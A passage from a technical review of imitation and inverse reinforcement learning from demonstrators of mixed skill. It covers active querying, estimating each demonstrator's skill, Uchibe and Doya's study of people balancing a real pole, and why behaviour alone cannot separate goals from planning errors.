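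For every number of experts tested, Sekhari and colleagues' learner did better with the same number of questions than one that asked at every step and received the same noisy answers. With a single expert, it learned more slowly than DAgger, a standard method that asks at every step, but needed far fewer answers. Compared with a learner that received the original policy's exact action each time, it did better only when there was one expert.

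They also compared it with MAMBA, which tries each expert from the current state, measures the reward, and follows the one that does best. MAMBA did better than the best single expert but never solved the task with two or more experts. MAMBA's theory assumes that in every state, some expert could take over and do well until the end. In this task, an expert that took over would soon leave its band and begin pushing at random.

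Asking the expert questions matters because recordings of an expert who makes random mistakes rarely show what to do after a long correct sequence. An expert who chooses the right action 62.5% of the time gets 20 in a row right only about once in 12,000 runs. Sekhari and colleagues prove that in some problems, the number of recordings needed doubles with each additional step, even though the expert clearly prefers the right action in every situation.

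This is the clearest cart-pole example of experts who share a goal but differ in skill, although the learner copies actions and never infers a reward. Its success depends on the unskilled experts' actions looking random. If one expert were trying to reach a target while the others balanced the pole, that expert would also show a clear preference for certain actions, and the learner would copy it wherever its preference was the clearest.

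### Estimating skill from who did what

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, present a method for learning from demonstrators of unknown skill. It assumes that all demonstrators share the same two policies, one optimal and one suboptimal, and differ only in α_i, the share of demonstrator i's steps that come from the optimal policy.

The learner starts by predicting which demonstrator produced each step. Suppose 90% of Anna's steps and 10% of Ben's come from the optimal policy, and they give equally many steps. A step that only the optimal policy would take then comes from Anna with probability 0.9, and one that only the suboptimal policy would take comes from her with probability 0.1. The learner uses such differences to score how likely each step is to be optimal. It then re-estimates each person's share of optimal steps as the fraction of their steps that score above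 0.5, and repeats. If the estimated shares are nearly the same for everyone, it starts again from new random values.

The learner can't tell from the data alone which of the two kinds of step is good. Shares of 0.1 for Anna and 0.9 for Ben would fit just as well with the labels swapped, so the learner asks an expert to judge a few steps. Pan and colleagues used five judged steps, though one worked about as well.

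A simulated robot then practises with the scores as its reward, while the learner keeps correcting them. The tests used six demonstrators with 5,000 steps each. The last column of the table shows results for GAIL, the adversarial imitation method, trained only on the truly optimal steps.

| Robot | Range of true shares | Best competing method | Pan and colleagues | GAIL, optimal steps only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
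| Ant | 0.1–0.9 | 1,744 | 6,085 | 5,660 |
| Ant | 0.05–0.15 | 1,473 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.1–0.9 | 4,336 | 8,751 | 9,278 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.05–0.15 | 3,976 | 7,335 | 9,194 |
| Swimmer | 0.1–0.9 | 116 | 305 | 294 |
| Swimmer | 0.05–0.15 | 49 | 195 | 244 |
| Walker | 0.1–0.9 | 1,187 | 3,959 | 3,703 |
| Walker | 0.05–0.15 | 1,140 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

When skill varied widely, the learner's estimates of each demonstrator's share of optimal steps had an average error below 0.004. When all the demonstrators performed poorly, it overestimated every share. For the walker, it estimated 0.18 for a demonstrator whose true share was 0.05 and 0.29 for one whose true share was 0.15, though it ranked all six demonstrators correctly. At first, only 43% of the steps it labelled optimal for the walker were optimal, but corrections during practice raised this to 92%.

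The tests suited the method because Pan and colleagues built each dataset by mixing steps from a fully trained policy and an early version of it, exactly as the model assumes. They also gave the learner the fraction of all steps to treat as optimal during training. On the ant task with poor demonstrators, raising that fraction from the correct 0.1 to 0.2 reduced the score from 5,932 to 1,757.

The method would also find two kinds of step if Anna were mostly a balancer and Ben mostly a target-seeker. The expert who judged the sample would then be choosing between two goals, and the learner would label the other person unskilled. The model also allows only one way of being wrong, so it would not fit novices who each make their own consistent mistakes, as people often do.

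## People balancing a real pole

Most experiments so far used simulated experts with known rewards, so researchers could check what the learner inferred. They can't do this with people, whose rewards are unknown. Uchibe and Doya (2021), in *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters*, recorded seven people balancing a real pole and inferred a reward for each. It is hard to say why the inferred rewards differed.

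### Seven people and two poles

The pole hung from a base that the subject could move left, right, up and down. The subject had to swing the pole up, slow it down and balance it upright. There were two poles, one 73 cm long and the other 29 cm. After some practice, each subject had 15 trials with each pole. A trial ended when the subject had kept the pole upright for three seconds, or after 40 seconds.

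A short pole is harder to balance because it falls faster. With the lengths in Uchibe and Doya's simulation, and with the base held still, a small lean roughly doubles in 0.2 seconds for the long pole and triples for the short one. Someone who takes 0.2 seconds to react therefore has a larger error to correct with the short pole.

The recordings contain the pole's angle, the base's position and the speeds of both, but not the forces that the subject applied. Because the data include states but not actions, behaviour cloning cannot be applied directly.

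### Alternating between a reward and a policy

Uchibe and Doya's method, entropy-regularised imitation learning (ERIL), models each subject as soft-optimal and repeats four steps.

1. The learner runs its current policy in a simulation of the pole and stores the results.
2. A first classifier learns to distinguish the states the learner reached from those the person reached.
3. A second classifier learns to distinguish the learner's steps from the person's. As in AIRL, training it also trains the reward r in its formula, here together with a value function V.
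4. The learner holds r fixed, improves its policy and V by reinforcement learning, and returns to step 1.

One version of ERIL needs no actions. Its second classifier estimates the probability that a step from s to s' came from the person as

exp(βf)/(1 + exp(βf)), with f = r(s) − g(s)/β + γV(s') − V(s)

Here β is a positive number that the researchers choose, and g(s) is the first classifier's log-odds that the learner rather than the person reached s. Subtracting g accounts for how often the learner and the person each visit a state, so r and V only have to explain what happens next. The last two terms have the form of potential shaping. Because r depends only on the state, it can't easily absorb these terms, so Uchibe and Doya expect to recover r up to a constant.

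For the pole, they gave the reward the form

r(s) = exp(−½(s − m)ᵀP(s − m))

The reward peaks at the state m, and the matrix P sets how quickly it falls in each direction. A neural network computes m and P from the state, a code for the subject and a code for the pole. The subject code is a list with a 1 in that person's place and 0 everywhere else. Every subject's recordings train the same network, but the reward it produces depends on the subject code. The policy and value networks take the same codes. Unlike reward network distillation, ERIL doesn't split the reward into a shared part and a personal part.

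### Rewards and predictions

Subject 7 did best with both poles. Some subjects failed, but the paper is inconsistent about which ones. Uchibe and Doya kept the failed runs as demonstrations.

The plots show the inferred rewards of Subjects 2, 4 and 7 against the pole's angle and angular velocity. All three could balance the long pole, but their inferred rewards for it differed. Subject 7's reward was about the same for both poles, while that of Subject 4, who did poorly with the short pole, changed considerably. The plots hold the base's position fixed, so they can't show whether anyone also preferred a particular place for the base, as the target-seeker does.

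Uchibe and Doya tested each learned policy by measuring how probable it made the subject's next state in recordings not used for training. They compared ERIL with three methods that also work without recorded actions. GAIfO is a version of GAIL whose classifier takes pairs of successive states, while IRLGAN's classifier takes single states. BCO estimates the missing actions from successive states, then trains a policy to imitate them. The version of ERIL without actions predicted best for both poles. Another version, which estimated the actions as BCO does, was about as good for the long pole but worse for the short one.

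These results are good evidence that ERIL captured how people moved, including people who were bad at the task. They are weaker evidence about rewards, because many rewards can produce the same policy.

Uchibe and Doya also tested each policy on recordings of other subjects and the other pole. The policy learned from Subject 4's runs with the long pole predicted that subject's long-pole runs best, while the policy learned from the same subject's short-pole runs predicted them poorly. For Subject 7, the two policies did about equally well. Uchibe and Doya conclude that Subject 4 used different reward functions for the two poles and that Subject 7 used similar ones.

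The test can't establish this, because the same goal calls for different movements with different poles. Suppose a person only wants to right the pole with the least effort, measured by the squared acceleration of the base. Near upright, this person should respond to the pole's angular velocity 1.6 times as strongly with the long pole as with the short one. A policy learned with one pole could therefore fit the other badly even if the goal never changed. A better test would use the reward inferred from the short pole to plan movements in a simulation of the long pole, then compare them with the subject's real movements.

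### Five explanations for a different reward

Everyone had the same task, so a difference in inferred reward does not necessarily mean that people wanted different things. At least five causes could produce such a difference.

| Possible cause | Effect on the recordings | Data that would help to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | One person avoids fast swings | Runs in which slow swings earn a known bonus |
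| Skill | Corrections vary from one attempt to the next | Many attempts from the same starting position |
| Motor limits | Corrections come late or are too weak | Separate measurements of reaction time and strength |
| Belief about the pole | Someone who expects a slow fall waits too long | The person's predictions of how a released pole will fall |
| Learning | Early failures and later successes look like one style | Separate fits to early and late trials |

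The design separates the effect of the person from the effect of the pole, but not these five causes from one another. Any of the five could explain a difference between two subjects using the same pole. But a fixed preference can't by itself explain why one subject behaves differently with each pole. Subject 4's results therefore point towards skill, motor limits or beliefs, although some people may care less about doing well at a task they find frustrating.

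### Why behaviour can't separate goals from planning

Mindermann and Armstrong argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that observing behaviour can never solve this problem on its own. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p. The planner is a function that takes a reward and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

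Any reward is compatible with a subject's observed policy π under some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return π. The table applies this argument to a subject who keeps dropping the short pole.

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to earn reward but reacts late | Positive when the pole is up | Wants to balance the pole and lacks the skill |
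| Always returns π | 0 everywhere | Wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the subject takes, 0 for others | Wants to make exactly these movements and never errs |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action the subject takes, 0 for others | Hates these movements and always chooses the worst option |
| The first planner, applied to the reward with its sign reversed | Negative when the pole is up | Wants the pole to fall and plans backwards |

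Only the first explanation seems sensible, but Mindermann and Armstrong show that a preference for simple explanations won't reliably pick it out. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A program that describes any fitting pair can compute π by applying the planner to the reward. A few more lines turn π into the second, third or fourth pair in the table, so none of these can be much more complex than the simplest pair that fits. Reversing the signs in a sensible pair also takes only a few lines, so simplicity can hardly distinguish someone's reward from its opposite.

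They also argue that the sensible pair is probably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify each bias precisely, including how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when questioned. This claim about complexity is a conjecture, and the proofs assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short.

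More data may not help. Observing a second environment can resolve the ambiguity for an expert known to be rational, but here the choice of planner can explain whatever the person does in the new environment. Comparing people doesn't help either, because the third planner in the table could fit all seven subjects, each with a reward for that subject's own movements. Not knowing the reward can lead to large losses, since every reward remains possible. Whatever policy an assistant follows, its loss under at least one reward is at least half of the largest loss possible.

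Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about people's rewards or planning that observation can't supply. They point out that people often agree about what others want, so people must share such assumptions. The tests suggested above also depend on them, since a reaction-time test measures a motor limit only if the person is trying to react quickly.

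ERIL assumes that each subject is soft-optimal in the simulated physics. This makes the reward possible to calculate, but if a subject reacts late or misjudges the pole, the learner must treat the error as preference or randomness. With a more realistic model of the person, fewer of these errors should end up in the inferred reward.

### Noise that looks like reluctance

Strong movements are less precise than gentle ones. Suppose a cart is 1 unit from its target and the expert has one push. A push of strength u moves the cart by u on average, with a standard deviation of σu. If r is the weight on effort, the expected cost is

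(1 − u)² + σ²u² + ru²

The best push is u = 1/(1 + σ² + r), where σ measures imprecision and r is the weight on effort. Imprecision therefore discourages strong pushes exactly as a dislike of effort does. With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.05, a learner that ignores imprecision infers an effort weight of 0.30, six times the true value.

Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, include this kind of noise in the model. They also allow for sensory noise that grows with the size of the signal, so the person acts on an estimate of the state. For each candidate cost function, their method works out the best way to estimate the state and act on that estimate. It then steps through the recording, tracking what the person probably believed and calculating how likely each next movement was. Finally, it selects the cost function that makes the recording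 most likely.

In simulated reaching movements, the average error in the inferred costs, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.027 when the model included signal-dependent noise and 1.766 when it didn't. Replacing that noise with constant noise of the correct average size still gave an error of 0.702. Even from noisy positions alone, the method could estimate what the simulated person believed about position, speed and acceleration.

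This shows how badly a missing noise model can distort an inferred reward. But the learner was given the dynamics and the noise, and had to infer only a few cost weights. In the test on real reaching data, which came from a monkey, the inferred costs reproduced the movements convincingly, but there was no independent measure of the monkey's true costs. Applying the method to pole balancing would require a noise model for each subject and an extension to large swings, which its linear equations don't cover.

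### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

A learner can infer opposite preferences from the same actions, depending on what it assumes the expert believes. In the two-state cart from the first section, the expert pushes right three quarters of the time. The place reward of 2.20 for being on the right explains this if the expert understands the controls, but a reward of 2.20 for being on the left explains it equally well if the expert wrongly believes the controls are crossed.

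In their 2026 survey, Rawat and Rust treat inferring the reward, the beliefs about transitions and the discount factor as a single problem. Behaviour alone can't determine all three. For the two-state cart, there are nine unknown numbers (four in the reward, four in the beliefs, and the discount factor), but the policy supplies only two. Economists often assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. They can then estimate the beliefs from data on what happens, but this rules out the mistaken beliefs that might explain a novice's behaviour.

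The opposite approach is to assume the reward and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players, in which Anderson and colleagues assumed that a server gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing. With further assumptions about the form of the beliefs, they could infer how each server thought serve direction affected the chance of winning. One could also analyse the pole data by assuming that everyone wanted three seconds upright and inferring what each subject believed about the pole. This would attribute to beliefs whatever ERIL attributes to preferences, so fitting both models to the same runs could not show which is right.

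*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that a learned reward can reflect people's beliefs and constraints as well as their preferences when the model leaves out part of the state. A person with a reaction delay responds to where the pole was a moment ago. ERIL's state contains only the pole's current position and velocity, so the delay could appear in the learned reward as a preference.

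### How a wrong model distorts the reward

A model of the expert is always somewhat wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that even very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

Potential shaping shows how this can happen. Suppose the expert's discount factor is 0.99 but the learner assumes 0.98. Let Φ be 100 on the right of the track and 0 on the left. Adding 0.99Φ(s') − Φ(s) to the expert's reward doesn't change the expert's behaviour. Under the learner's assumed discount factor, the shaping term that leaves behaviour unchanged is instead 0.98Φ(s') − Φ(s). The difference, 0.01Φ(s'), is a bonus of 1 per step for moving to or staying on the right. Since the expert behaves the same way with or without the addition, the learner must infer the wrong reward in at least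 one of the two cases. A larger Φ makes the error larger.

An earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), proves that nearly all models of the expert are sensitive to a wrong discount factor or wrong transitions if the learned reward must have exactly the right best policies. The paper adds that if the assumed values are nearly correct, the best policies will presumably be similar. The later result shows that a small error isn't always safe, but it concerns what can happen across all possible rewards, and a learner that allows fewer rewards may be less vulnerable to such errors. ERIL's reward, for example, depends only on the state, which rules out most potential shaping.

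ERIL may still have the wrong physics. Uchibe and Doya's simulation puts the pole's centre of mass a full pole length from the base, which is accurate only if nearly all the weight is at the tip. If the pole were a uniform rod, a small lean would grow about 22% faster than in the simulation. If a person righted such a rod with the least possible effort, their movements would fail Kalman's test from the cart-pole section when analysed using the simulated pole. No cost on states and effort without terms that multiply the two could explain the movements exactly, even though the person had planned perfectly.

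### Demonstrators who are still learning

Most methods assume that the expert's policy stays the same throughout the recordings. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) shows that a demonstrator who is still learning can reveal more about their preferences than one who has finished learning.

In the simplest example, one action usually yields an apple and the other a banana. The less reliable the actions are, the less an experienced demonstrator's choices reveal. If each action yields each fruit half of the time, those choices reveal nothing, but a beginner doesn't know that the actions are equivalent. Suppose the beginner gets 1 from a liked fruit and −1 from a disliked one, takes the first result as an estimate of that action's value, and chooses with β = 2. The beginner repeats the first action 88% of the time after a liked fruit and 12%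 of the time after a disliked one. This difference reveals the beginner's preference even though both actions are equally likely to yield the liked fruit.

Watching a demonstrator who is still learning can also remove the ambiguity due to potential shaping. Giles and Chan built a problem with four states and four possible rewards, in which an experienced demonstrator would behave the same way under all four rewards, so the learner could not tell from that behavior which reward was the true one. It eventually became certain of the true reward when it watched a demonstrator who was still learning by trial and error, with β = 5.

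They also tested a five-by-five grid with 25 possible rewards, so a learner with no data would give the true reward a probability of 4%. Demonstrators who were still learning could be more informative than experienced ones when choices were quite random (β = 2), but experienced demonstrators were more informative when choices were more reliable (β = 10).

These gains depend on the learner knowing which kind of demonstrator it is watching. When it mistook a beginner for an experienced demonstrator, or the reverse, it assigned the true reward a probability barely above 4% after 181 runs. Getting the details of the beginner's learning rule wrong did much less harm. In one case, the learner still assigned the true reward a probability of at least 20% under most of the settings it might assume. All the demonstrators were simulated, and people may not learn by any of these rules.

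Mistaking a beginner for an experienced demonstrator did the most harm in the earliest runs, which supports the common approach of letting people practise before recording them. Uchibe and Doya's subjects did practise, but their performance still changed over the 15 trials. ERIL encodes the subject and the pole but not the trial, so it fits one policy to all 15 trials.

A model of learning could use changes in a subject's technique as evidence of what the subject wants. A subject who repeats a technique after it keeps the pole up, and abandons it after the pole falls, probably wants the pole to stay up. This inference still requires an assumption about planning, because a person who wanted the pole to fall, but repeated whatever served that goal worst, would behave the same way.
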